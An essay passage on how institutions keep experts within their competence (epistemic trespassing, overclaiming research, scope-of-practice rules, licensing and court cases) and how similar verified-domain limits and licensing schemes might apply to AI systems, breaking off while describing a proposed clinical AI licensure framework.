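# How institutions keep experts within their competence, and what AI oversight can borrow

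## What it means for an expert or an AI system to leave its competence

An expert is a person whose training and experience make their judgment reliable on a certain range of questions. Outside that range, the same person may do no better than a layperson but still sound as sure as they do within it. Courts, licensing bodies and professions have long set out what practitioners may do, tested people before they practise, screened opinions before a jury hears them, and punished those who exceed their limits. AI systems raise a similar problem because their developers (the organisations that build them) and deployers (those that put them to use for a particular purpose) can test them on only some inputs and tasks, yet the systems still produce answers when given others. A person or an AI system overreaches by giving an opinion or acting outside its range of competence.

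Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against atomic weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When researchers tested these claims and did not find the promised effects, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. The philosopher Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, treats this as an example of a general fault, in which people competent in one field pass confident judgment in another where they lack competence.

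A hospital can get into the same position with software. Suppose it buys an AI system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The system did well when the developer tested it on X-rays of adults standing at fixed machines in a radiology department. A year later, the emergency ward starts sending it X-rays of small children and bedridden patients, taken with a portable machine. The files have the same format, so the software accepts them and returns a diagnosis in the usual layout. The staff have seen it be right for a year, so they trust it on the new X-rays too, much as the public extended a chemist's reputation to medicine.

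### What the trespasser lacks

Ballantyne defines a field by a set of questions, which can be very narrow, so the name of a university department is a poor guide to it. Someone is an expert in the field at a given time if they have enough of the relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably and enough skill to interpret it well. A trespasser lacks the evidence, the skill, or both. For example, a chemist who has read every trial of vitamin C might be unable to tell which were badly designed, while a statistician who could tell at once might know only two of the trials.

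Competence depends on whether a person's judgments are reliable, not on whether each one is true. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day despite many mistaken views, while someone who trespasses on another field and happens to be right has been lucky. Ballantyne objects only to holding confident opinions in other fields, not to looking into them.

Many questions belong to more than one field, which makes trespass more common. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on what caused the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period. Some questions become hybridized over time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers treated free will as a matter for conceptual analysis. Then neuroscientists and psychologists produced evidence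 that bore on it, and a metaphysician who kept working as before now lacked part of the relevant evidence.

An expert who notices that they have trespassed on another field can learn that field, as the philosopher Al Mele did with the science of free will, or retreat to a narrower question. Ballantyne thinks most other responses fail. Trespassers may say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. That is a good answer to astrologers, but establishing it usually takes knowledge of the other field. Or they may say that evidence from their own field already settles the question, but then it is odd that the debate continues. The most common defence is that skill carries over, because a trained scientist knows how to think and the new question requires nothing more.

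Psychologists have tested that last claim for more than a century, under the name of transfer. In a 1941 experiment that repeated one from 1908, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at an underwater target. The experimenters had explained refraction to only some of them, and when the depth of the target changed, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it. So some transfer happens, at least between similar tasks. In 1991 Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, followed by other historians and then the students. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, conclude that skills help less the further a person moves from their own field.

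Expertise transfers poorly to more distant tasks. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count this lack of transfer among the main findings of research on expertise. *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task but not changes in class* gives a small example. Fingerprint experts and novices both took about 11 seconds on a fingerprint task. On upside-down faces, the novices still took about 11 seconds, but the experts took nearly 22, and their skill with prints did not carry over. People can also correctly carry out a familiar method on a question it does not fit. Experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. About three quarters gave a number, and one boy explained that he only had to add.

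Ballantyne tests whether expertise transfers to a new field by looking for a track record in that field. For example, a classical pianist who claims to play bebop like Oscar Peterson should demonstrate it by playing. This demanding standard is the right one for AI systems.

### How much crossing is legitimate

Competence comes in degrees, and neighbouring fields such as law and accountancy share more of it than distant ones such as astrophysics and theology. An accountant who warns a client that a contract clause will trigger a tax bill is making a claim about law, and is very likely right, because accountants are trained in that part of the law. A surgeon and a pharmacist on the same ward can correct each other without trespassing, as long as each correction concerns something both have learned. On this view, experts are justified in crossing into another field much more often than Ballantyne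 allows.

Ballantyne could accept a good deal of this, since defining fields by their questions already makes the accountant an expert on that clause. The remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Presuming that outsiders are welcome does little harm between colleagues, because the pharmacist can object, but a patient or a juror cannot, so suspicion seems the better default for them. Ballantyne also allows a way into another field, called an "easement" after the right to walk over someone else's land. The outsider puts the answer to a colleague from that field and listens to the criticism.

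Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, concede that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but argue that these are not enough. To be justified, an outsider must also know how and to whom to defer, which means knowing which opinions to take seriously, how the existing debate is structured, and when dissent calls for caution. They regard this as know-how that comes from long experience in a field and that outsiders almost always lack. If they are right, reading up on another field does not make it safe for an expert to cross into it.

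Leaving the problem to the audience does not help much either. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that a layperson who tries to judge which of two experts is more trustworthy comes close to trespassing too, because that judgment also takes expertise. This is a reason to have institutions make the judgment, but they can be wrong about who the experts are. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that philosophers of religion have no obvious right to own questions about religion merely because they discuss them with one another. Larrick and Feiler's definition of expertise offers some protection because it requires superior performance that can be reproduced, which an astrologer can lack despite reasoning fluently and consistently.

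### Why experts do not notice the boundary

Pauling showed no sign of knowing that anything was wrong, and experimental evidence suggests that this is common. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning studied "overclaiming", which is claiming to know things that do not exist. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which the researchers had made up ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction", "annualized credit"). People who rated their knowledge of finance higher claimed to know more about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance.

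To test whether vanity explained the overclaiming, the researchers warned 49 participants in another experiment that some terms were fictitious. People became warier overall, but those who rated themselves highly still overclaimed more than the rest. The researchers also tested whether feeling expert was the cause, by giving some participants an easy quiz on American geography, others a hard one and others none. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable and were more likely to say they knew of invented places such as Cashmere, Oregon.

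These five studies, with 570 participants in all, are about people who feel like experts, though Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, presented them as a finding about experts. In a follow-up that pooled 17 studies, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found that people who really knew more about a topic overclaimed less. The effect was modest, and strongest among those who also thought of themselves as experts.

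Together the two papers describe the position of an expert outside their field rather well, though neither tested experts in that situation. Such a person can still feel like an expert while lacking the knowledge that would have restrained that feeling. In the 2015 experiments, however, confidence about a particular subject was associated with overclaiming in that subject. A chemist's confidence in chemistry should therefore do little harm in medicine unless the chemist mistakes a medical question for a chemical one, which could easily happen with vitamin C because it is a chemical.

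Experts can misjudge what they know even within their own field. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that people with more education were generally accurate in judging how well they could explain things, but overrated their ability on topics close to what they had studied, apparently because they had not noticed how much detail they had forgotten. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which computing professionals and undergraduates answered questions about information technology by giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the true value. The professionals' estimates were closer to the truth, but their ranges were narrower, and both groups' ranges contained the true value less than half the time. Experts who leave their field without noticing keep giving narrow ranges, even though their estimates are no longer as accurate.

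Another study in the same chapter points to a remedy. Without prompting, consumers who already knew a lot about a type of product learned less about a new allergy medicine than consumers who knew little, because they assumed there was nothing to learn. When the material included a cue that the product was new, they paid attention and learned more than the others.

### Training, testing and the verified domain

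A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. For the X-ray reader, these examples, called the training data, are films that radiologists have labelled as showing pneumonia or not. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the system until its answers mostly match the labels. The developer keeps some labelled films out of training and uses them to test the system.

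If the system gets 95% of the test films right, the developer may infer that it will get about 95% right on other films of the same kind, just as a pollster can generalize from a thousand voters to their country but not to the country next door. The *verified domain* is the range of inputs and tasks on which someone has tested a system's reliability and found it adequate. It can be narrower than the training data. If the developer trained the system on some films of children but never tested it on any, such films are outside the verified domain. A film outside the domain is an *out-of-domain input*. When the whole stream of inputs comes to differ from the one used for training or testing, as it did when the emergency ward began sending its films, engineers call this *distribution shift*.

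An ordinary classifier has no built-in way of detecting when an input is outside its competence, so it gives one of its two possible answers anyway. Developers can add a check for unfamiliar inputs, or let the system abstain (decline to answer) when its answer is unlikely to be reliable, but these measures do not always work.

The damage can be large even if the system never changes. Suppose it is right on 95% of cases inside its verified domain and on 60% outside. If *s* is the share of cases from outside, then

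overall accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − *s*) + 0.60 × *s* = 0.95 − 0.35*s*.

For every thousand films, a rise in the outside share from 5% to 30% has this effect:

| Outside share | Errors on inside films | Errors on outside films | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 93.25% |
| 30% | 35 of 700 | 120 of 300 | 84.5% |

Total errors more than double, from about 68 to 155, and the outside films' share of them rises from under a third to over three quarters. If the hospital reran the developer's original test, the system would still score 95%. The table also shows that even at the start, when only one film in twenty came from outside and the average looked fine, patients with outside films were getting readings that were wrong four times in ten.

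In practice the hospital would not know the 60% figure, because being outside the verified domain means that nobody has measured it. The true figure might be 40%, or it might be 95%, in which case the new films do no harm. A system may well be capable where no one has checked, but the hospital has no grounds for relying on it there.

### Systems without a home field

The X-ray reader at least has a clear purpose. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, learns from text on nearly every subject and accepts any question a user can type. Anyone could see that cancer treatment was some way from Pauling's home field, but a general-purpose model has no home field from which to measure that distance. It answers questions about leases, drug doses and Latin verbs with the same fluency. Its fluency on one subject is weak evidence of its competence on the others, so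 each has to be tested directly, just as the pianist has to sit down and play.

The boundary of an AI system's competence has to come from verification. If a law firm has tested a model on residential leases from one jurisdiction and found it reliable, those leases are the model's verified domain at that firm, even if the model can do much more. A bank that uses the same model to sort complaints has a different verified domain. Ballantyne's point that a person is an expert only at a particular time applies even more strongly to AI systems, because a developer can replace a model overnight, and a test of the old version does not automatically cover the new one.

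Limits on what a model may answer are likely to be hardest to set for questions that combine fields. A deployer might test a model separately on tax and divorce and get good results in both. A user might then ask who can claim a tax deduction on the house after a separation. Each half of the question resembles something in the tests, but nobody has tested the combination.

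## How permitted scope is defined, and what restricting it costs

Before anyone can keep an expert or an AI system within its competence, someone has to write down the limits. Legislatures, professional bodies and manufacturers do this in four main ways: a list of permitted acts, a general duty to stay within one's competence, a statement of intended use, and a set of operating conditions. How well each would suit an AI system depends on how closely the limits can match what someone has tested. With any of them, a limit that prevents bad work usually prevents some good work too.

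### Four ways of writing a boundary down

American states regulate nurse practitioners, nurses with graduate training in diagnosis and treatment, largely by listing the tasks they may perform. A statute sets out their *scope of practice*, the tasks their licence permits, such as ordering tests, diagnosing illness and prescribing drugs, and specifies which of these require a doctor's involvement. More than half the states let nurse practitioners do all of this independently, while Texas lets them prescribe only under an agreement with a doctor. A pharmacist can use the list to check whether a nurse practitioner may sign a prescription, but not whether that person knows much about the illness. Changing the list usually takes a new statute. Because the rules differ by state, a nurse practitioner who moves from Texas to Arizona gains the power to prescribe independently without any further training.

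Engineers and psychologists hold broad licences but must practise only within their competence. Under the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, engineers may take on work only if education or experience has qualified them in the specific technical field. The American Psychological Association's code has a similar limit that also covers the people a psychologist works with, so someone trained to treat adults should not assume competence with children. Practitioners judge their own limits and can revise them after further training. These limits can match actual competence more closely than a statute could, but they rely on practitioners noticing where their competence ends, and the experiments on overclaiming suggest that they often do not. A licensing board normally reviews a practitioner's judgment only after someone complains.

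Manufacturers of medical devices define an *intended use*, the purpose and conditions for which they offer the product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves a device for stated indications, and a manufacturer that wants to sell it for a substantially different use must go back to the agency. The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to a system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider (usually the developer) describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including its context and conditions. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions. A deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties.

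These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For systems embedded in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry body.

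Automated driving has the most concrete boundaries of the four. SAE International, an engineering association that sets the industry's vocabulary, defines an *operational design domain* as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as types of road, weather and time of day. In 2023 California gave Mercedes-Benz a permit for its Drive Pilot system on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones and heavy rain or fog. The manufacturer proposes the conditions and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approves them. A vehicle can measure many of them as it drives, so its software may be able to act before the vehicle leaves them.

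An operational design domain includes only the conditions that a system is *designed* for. If a manufacturer designed a car for rain but tested it only on dry roads, rain would be in the car's operational design domain but not in its verified domain.

| Form of boundary | Who draws it | How precise it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted acts | Legislature, with details from a licensing board | Clear about acts, with no information about individual skill | Usually the legislature |
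| Duty to stay within competence | Each practitioner | As precise as the practitioner's self-knowledge | The practitioner, subject to later review |
| Intended use | Manufacturer or AI provider | Anything from one sentence to a detailed description | The manufacturer, often with a regulator's approval |
| Operating conditions | Manufacturer | Often measurable, as with speed or location | The manufacturer, with approval where a permit requires it |

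### A doctor's freedom and a device's label

Once the FDA has approved a drug for one illness, an American doctor may prescribe it for another, a practice called off-label use. Federal law protects the same freedom for devices, so a device's indication restricts what its manufacturer may market it for but leaves the doctor largely free. The justification is that a doctor can judge whether an unapproved use makes sense for a particular patient and is accountable for the decision.

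Doctors use this freedom often. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that 21% of the use of common drugs was off-label, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support.

Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, followed 46,021 patients in Quebec. The rate of adverse events was 12.5 per 10,000 person-months for approved uses and 19.7 for off-label uses. But the rate was only 13.2 for off-label uses with strong evidence, compared with 21.7 for those without it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. Still, it suggests that the evidence for a use matters more than whether the use is on the label.

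An AI system that acts on its own should therefore have limits more like a device's than a doctor's. If it goes beyond its approved use, no clinician has judged that the new use is sensible. But its limits should be able to widen as new tests come in, because a label that nobody updates can exclude well-supported uses.

### A proposed licence, and seven bans

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would treat AI both as a provider and as a device. It would license companies that run clinical AI services as a new type of healthcare provider. A member of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model laws among state legislators, submitted a version to the council as a draft titled *Clinical AI Services Act*.

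Each licence would have a class and a level. Class A covers services that rely on the state's authority over medical practice, Class B covers systems that the FDA has cleared or approved, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring without diagnosis. The level depends on how independently the system acts and how serious the patient's condition is. A system that only gives advice about a chronic, non-critical illness needs no licence. An advisory system needs level L1 if people rely on its advice in place of clinical judgment in a critical illness. A system that acts under a human clinician's supervision generally needs L2, and one that acts alone always needs L3.

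Placing a patient in this scheme can require the same skill that the licence covers. A severe headache may be a migraine or a bleed in the brain, and the bill has different rules for chronic and critical conditions. It classifies the condition by what was reasonably known at the time, so a company is not at fault merely because a later diagnosis was worse. That is fair to the company, but the system's permitted scope can then depend on its own first assessment.

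Within its class and level, a system may perform acts that fit its "validated technical specifications, training data, intended use case, and performance parameters" and meet the standard of care expected of a human clinician. This rule comes close to limiting a system to its verified domain, and the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act*, a summary of the bill, compares it to the FDA's demand for clinical evidence. However, the company submits these specifications, and the bill does not define "validated" or specify how finely the company must describe the inputs it tested. The regulator may, but need not, set benchmarks that include results for subgroups of patients.

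Tightening the rules for all licensees would be hard. Any general rule or benchmark that materially restricts what they may do needs the votes of two thirds of a nine-member board, or six members. The regulator must also find that substantial evidence shows a risk to patients and that no milder measure would deal with it. Four members can block a restriction, so the board's four health professionals could do so alone, as could its four experts from fields such as AI and health technology. The regulator has more power over individual newcomers. During their provisional period, normally two years, it may limit them to particular diseases or have doctors review their first cases.

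The bill also presumes that AI services within its scope are authorised unless someone identifies a "specific, data-backed safety risk". This is a poor rule for untested inputs. If nobody has tested a system on pregnant patients, there may be no data showing a risk to them, even though no data show that it is safe.

Other states have closed a whole occupation to AI. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. The Illinois law, from August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with safeguards, for tasks such as keeping notes, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients.

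A ban like this is easy to understand and does not require a regulator to judge any system's competence, but it treats a system that has done well in a trial the same as one that nobody has tested. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults who had symptoms of, or were at risk of, depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use a chatbot called Therabot or join a waiting list. Symptoms improved more among those who used it. Researchers supervised the conversations and the comparison group got no treatment, so the trial does not show that Therabot could safely replace a therapist. Still, developers can produce evidence about particular uses, as this trial did, and a flat ban gives them no way to benefit from it.

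### What a job name leaves out

Nobody can tell from a job name like "therapy" or "primary care" which inputs an AI developer has tested. Job names work tolerably well for people because their training is standardized. A family nurse practitioner has studied the care of children, adults and the elderly and has treated patients under supervision, so an employer can infer a good deal from the title. AI developers share no such curriculum, so two systems sold for primary care may have been trained and tested in entirely different ways.

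*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the difference can be. The study tested three systems that distinguish malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using 656 images that covered a range of skin tones and included uncommon diseases. The task was the same as in the systems' original tests, but a standard measure of how well they ranked malignant lesions above benign ones fell by 27% to 36%. They had particular trouble with dark skin and uncommon diseases. A licence for "skin cancer screening" would have covered both the original images and the new ones.

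Defining the boundary by operating conditions could work better. The hospital might limit its X-ray reader to chest films of adults, taken in a radiology department on fixed machines of named models. The hospital could check most of these conditions automatically from the image file and the patient's record, and the emergency ward's films of children would fail.

Language models are harder to describe this way. Engineers know that speed, light and rain affect driving, but nobody has a comparable list of what makes a legal question difficult for a model. A law firm could specify the language, jurisdiction and type of document and still miss an odd clause that interacts with another ten pages later. Developers can also overlook a condition that matters. If a dermatology dataset does not record skin tone, its developer cannot report results by skin tone or set a limit based on them.

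So a written boundary should include a description of the tests behind it, and a deployer should treat the job name as a label for that description. The description would take longer to write and be duller to read than a name like "primary care". Requiring it would also shrink the permitted scope of many systems considerably, and some of the resulting harm would fall on people who need care.

### What narrow limits cost patients

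The best evidence on the cost of restricting scope comes from rules on nurse practitioners, because states have relaxed them at different times and researchers can compare the results. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier, Park and colleagues, 2016) used insurance claims and found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3% to 16%. It found no sign that the rules affected infant mortality or malpractice premiums, although both are crude measures of the quality of a check-up.

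Widening the permitted scope also seems to help people get care. *Nurse Practitioner Independence, Health Care Utilization, and Health Outcomes* (Traczynski and Udalova, 2018) compared states before and after they let nurse practitioners work independently. Routine check-ups became more frequent, and emergency visits fell for conditions that earlier care can often control. *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered* (Alexander and Schnell, 2019) found that letting nurse practitioners prescribe independently improved self-reported mental health and reduced deaths related to mental illness. The gains were concentrated in places with too few psychiatrists, where people who can't see a nurse practitioner may go untreated.

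These studies measure the effects of a rule across a whole state, not whether nurse practitioners do the work as well as doctors. That seems to depend on the work. In *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians*, Mundinger and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 1,316 patients in New York to either a doctor or a nurse practitioner with the same authority. Six months later, the researchers found no significant difference in the patients' reported health, though six months is a short time for judging the care of chronic illness.

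*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) found a different result in emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where nurse practitioners could treat patients without a doctor's supervision. A patient's chance of seeing a nurse practitioner depended partly on how many happened to be on duty, so the researchers could compare similar patients. Those who saw nurse practitioners stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospitalisations within 30 days than those who saw doctors.

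Both results can be right, because clinics and emergency departments handle different cases. Performance also varies widely around the averages. When Chan and Chen compared randomly chosen pairs, the nurse practitioner did better than the doctor 38% of the time. A rule based on professional titles therefore excludes many people who could do the work better than many of those it allows.

Wider scope can have side effects too. *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing* (Currie, Li and Schnell, 2023) found that general practitioners prescribed more opioids and anti-anxiety drugs after their states let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs independently. The researchers think the new competition made doctors more willing to give patients what they wanted.

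On balance, the evidence supports wide scope for nurse practitioners in routine care, especially where doctors are scarce, and more caution in emergency care. The argument about access also applies to AI, since a patient who waits four months for a dermatologist is at risk too. But nurse practitioners had completed years of training and examinations before any state widened their scope, and a developer has to supply equivalent evidence for each use of an AI system. That evidence is easier to gather in one respect, because a hospital can run a model on a thousand past cases before deciding where to use it, whereas it cannot have every nurse practitioner treat the same thousand patients.

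### Who benefits from a boundary

Critics of scope rules argue that professions use them to keep out competitors. Kleiner and colleagues found some support for this. Doctors earned more and nurse practitioners earned less where rules restricted nurse practitioners' prescribing.

A clearer example reached the US Supreme Court in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Dentists in North Carolina had complained about non-dentists who whitened teeth more cheaply. The state's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, sent the whiteners at least 47 letters ordering them to stop. The Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the market it regulates is open to antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it.

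The Cicero Institute says its two-thirds rule is a response to protectionism and will keep decisions from turning into professional "turf wars". The concern is legitimate, but the bill requires a two-thirds vote only to tighten a rule, not to loosen one. That doesn't guard against companies that sell clinical AI, which profit from a wide scope just as doctors profit from a narrow one. Requiring published test results for any change in scope would protect better against both groups.

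### How far free speech limits the state

The First Amendment also limits how American states can restrict expert work, because much of that work consists of talking and writing. A state that restricts who may give an opinion may have to justify the restriction in court.

Mats Järlström trained in electrical engineering in Sweden but had no American licence. In 2013 his wife got a ticket from a red-light camera in Oregon. He spent three years studying the formula for the length of yellow lights and concluded that it failed to account for drivers who slow down to turn. He took his findings to several people, including the physicist who had created the formula. The state's engineering board fined him $500 for publicly criticising the formula and for calling himself an engineer.

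Järlström sued, and the board conceded that it had applied its rules to him unconstitutionally. In *Järlström v. Aldridge*, the magistrate judge, Beckerman (2018), left the licensing requirement in place because Järlström had been speaking on his own behalf, whereas the state has broad power to regulate people who provide professional engineering services to clients. According to the Oregon State Board of Examiners for Engineering & Land Surveying's *Judge Issues Opinion and Order in U.S. District Court for Oregon* (2019), the court removed "engineer" on its own from the list of protected titles but kept "professional engineer", and Järlström did not appeal. He was an outsider who had done the kind of work that Ballantyne asks of people who enter another field, and he was right; in 2020 the Institute of Transportation Engineers included a version of his correction in its guidelines.

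The Oregon case left open what happens when an unlicensed person gives an opinion for someone else's benefit. Wayne Nutt worked as a chemical engineer from 1967 to 2013 under an exemption for engineers in industry. In 2020 he agreed to testify for North Carolina homeowners whose drainage system had flooded during Hurricane Florence, and he calculated how much water a partly blocked pipe could carry. The state's engineering board told him this was unlicensed practice, which is a misdemeanour.

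In *Nutt v. Ritter* (2023), a federal judge in the Eastern District of North Carolina held that the state could not apply its licensing law to expert testimony by unlicensed people or to reports written for that testimony. The state licensing board had argued that Nutt, a chemical engineer, was not competent to give opinions on stormwater. Nutt replied that he had spent years working on trenches that carried water away from buildings, though these were simpler than the homeowners' system. The judge did not decide whether he was competent. The board lost because it had not shown that it seriously considered milder measures, such as relying on its existing rule that only licensed engineers may officially stamp a report.

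In most states an engineering licence covers every branch of the profession, so a licensed chemical engineer could have written the same report, subject only to the general duty to stay within their competence.

The ruling is final because the board let the deadline for an appeal pass, according to Suderman (2024), writing for the Institute for Justice, which represented Nutt. But it is only a trial court's decision, and the same board soon won a related case in a higher court. In *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter* (2024), a drone operator challenged the board's claim that he was surveying land without a licence. A unanimous panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the licensing requirement as a regulation of conduct, the Carolina Journal reported.

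The U.S. Supreme Court has since made it harder for states to defend rules about advice in that way. Colorado forbids licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, a practice called conversion therapy. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to those conversations. The Court ruled for her eight to one in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), decided on 31 March 2026. The majority held that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it allowed her to support a client's identity but not to help a client who wanted to change it. It also held that calling her words a treatment did not make them conduct.

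The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, which had applied too lenient a test. It did not strike down the whole law, and Chiles had not challenged the ban on physical methods. In dissent, Justice Jackson argued that states have long regulated medical care and do not lose that power when the care consists of speech. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation* (2026) reported that 23 states have conversion therapy bans, and that the ruling raises doubts about how far licensing boards can police harmful practices that involve speech.

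Limits based on competence stand a better chance of being upheld. The majority observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with practitioners' qualifications, and contrasted this with dictating their point of view. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a law restricting the content of treatment without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question". A rule that only counsellors with special training may treat eating disorders would probably be a law of this kind, and the Court has not decided how strictly judges should review such laws.

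None of these cases involved AI, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that it was. If higher courts do protect it, state bans on AI therapy will be open to the same objection that defeated North Carolina's board, which was that the state had not tried something milder first. A state that instead required evidence of reliability for each use would have a stronger answer, because it would be restricting systems for uses in which nobody has shown they are reliable, regardless of the opinions they express.

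## Proving competence before practice begins

A written limit is little use to a hospital unless someone has shown that the person or system performs well within it. Professions gather that evidence in stages, starting with a broad test of knowledge and ending with permission for particular tasks. Some health-policy researchers want to put medical AI through the same stages, and Utah is already testing a version of one of them, supervised practice, with real patients.

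### From examination to privileges

American doctors take a three-part national exam, the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and treat patients under supervision as residents. After one to three years of residency, depending on the state, they can get a licence that covers all of medicine and surgery. A licensed psychiatrist could open a liposuction clinic, and the licensing board might not get involved until something went wrong.

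A hospital would not let a psychiatrist perform surgery. Hospitals grant *privileges*, which are permissions for particular procedures. A surgeon applies for each operation or group of related operations, and colleagues check the surgeon's training and recent cases, which often must reach a minimum number. Someone usually observes or reviews the first few operations, and the hospital reconsiders the privileges every two or three years.

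Keyhole gallbladder surgery shows why a licence is not enough. American surgeons' licences already covered it, so they took it up within a few years around 1990, many after a short course. Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The Learning Curve for Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, studied 8,839 of these operations by 55 surgeons. They found that 90% of the bile duct injuries happened in a surgeon's first 30 operations, and estimated that the risk of injury fell from 1.7% in the first operation to 0.17% in the fiftieth. In 1992, New York's health department had called for at least 15 supervised operations before a surgeon worked alone, which was too few by these figures.

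Aviation has a similar arrangement. To captain a jet or any aircraft over 12,500 pounds, an American pilot needs a *type rating* in addition to a pilot's certificate, and earns it by passing a flight test for that model. To carry passengers, the pilot must also have made three take-offs and three landings in that type within the past 90 days.

These narrow permissions keep people within their competence better than the general licence does, because someone else checks them before the work starts. A hospital can refuse to book the operating theatre, and an airline can leave a pilot off the roster, whereas under a general licence people mostly judge for themselves what they are competent to do. The psychiatrist's own clinic, however, may have no committee to make that check.

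Someone also has to decide when two tasks are similar enough for one permission to cover both. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing 737 pilots fly the new 737 MAX on their existing rating after a short computer course. The course did not cover new software that could push the nose down when a sensor failed. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. The agency then required simulator training.

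### What scores and case counts predict

Doctors who score higher on exams seem to give somewhat better care. *Association Between Licensure Examination Scores and Practice in Primary Care* (Tamblyn et al., 2002) followed 912 family doctors in Quebec. Those with higher scores referred more women for mammograms, and those who knew more about drugs wrote fewer prescriptions that were unsafe for the patient.

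Gray, Vandergrift, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, studied 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors. The seven-day death rate was 8% lower, in relative terms, for patients of doctors in the top quarter on the specialty exam than for patients of those in the bottom quarter. The ratings that supervisors had given the same doctors during residency predicted no such difference. This counts against the assumption that supervised practice is the more realistic test, though supervisors may simply be reluctant to give low marks.

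How often a surgeon does an operation matters more for some operations than others. *Surgeon Volume and Operative Mortality in the United States* (Birkmeyer, Stukel, Siewers and colleagues, 2003) compared surgeons who did an operation rarely with those who did it often. Patients of the low-volume surgeons had 1.24 times the odds of dying for lung removal and 3.61 times the odds for pancreatic surgery.

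Concentrating on one operation seems to help too. *Surgeon Specialization and Operative Mortality in United States* (Sahni, Dalton, Cutler and colleagues, 2016) measured what share of a surgeon's work a given operation made up. In six of eight operations, surgeons with a higher share had fewer deaths, even after the researchers accounted for how often each surgeon did the operation. Good surgeons may attract more patients of one kind, so practice may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results favour granting permission separately for each operation, since a surgeon with a lot of experience may have little in the operation concerned.

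### Two proposals for licensing clinical AI

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, JAMA, 29 April 2026) proposes that AI systems go through the same sequence as human doctors. Bergman gave Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the USMLE and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then see a set number of patients in the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases.

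A system that did well would get a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years. A new federal office would certify systems, and its decisions would bind the states.

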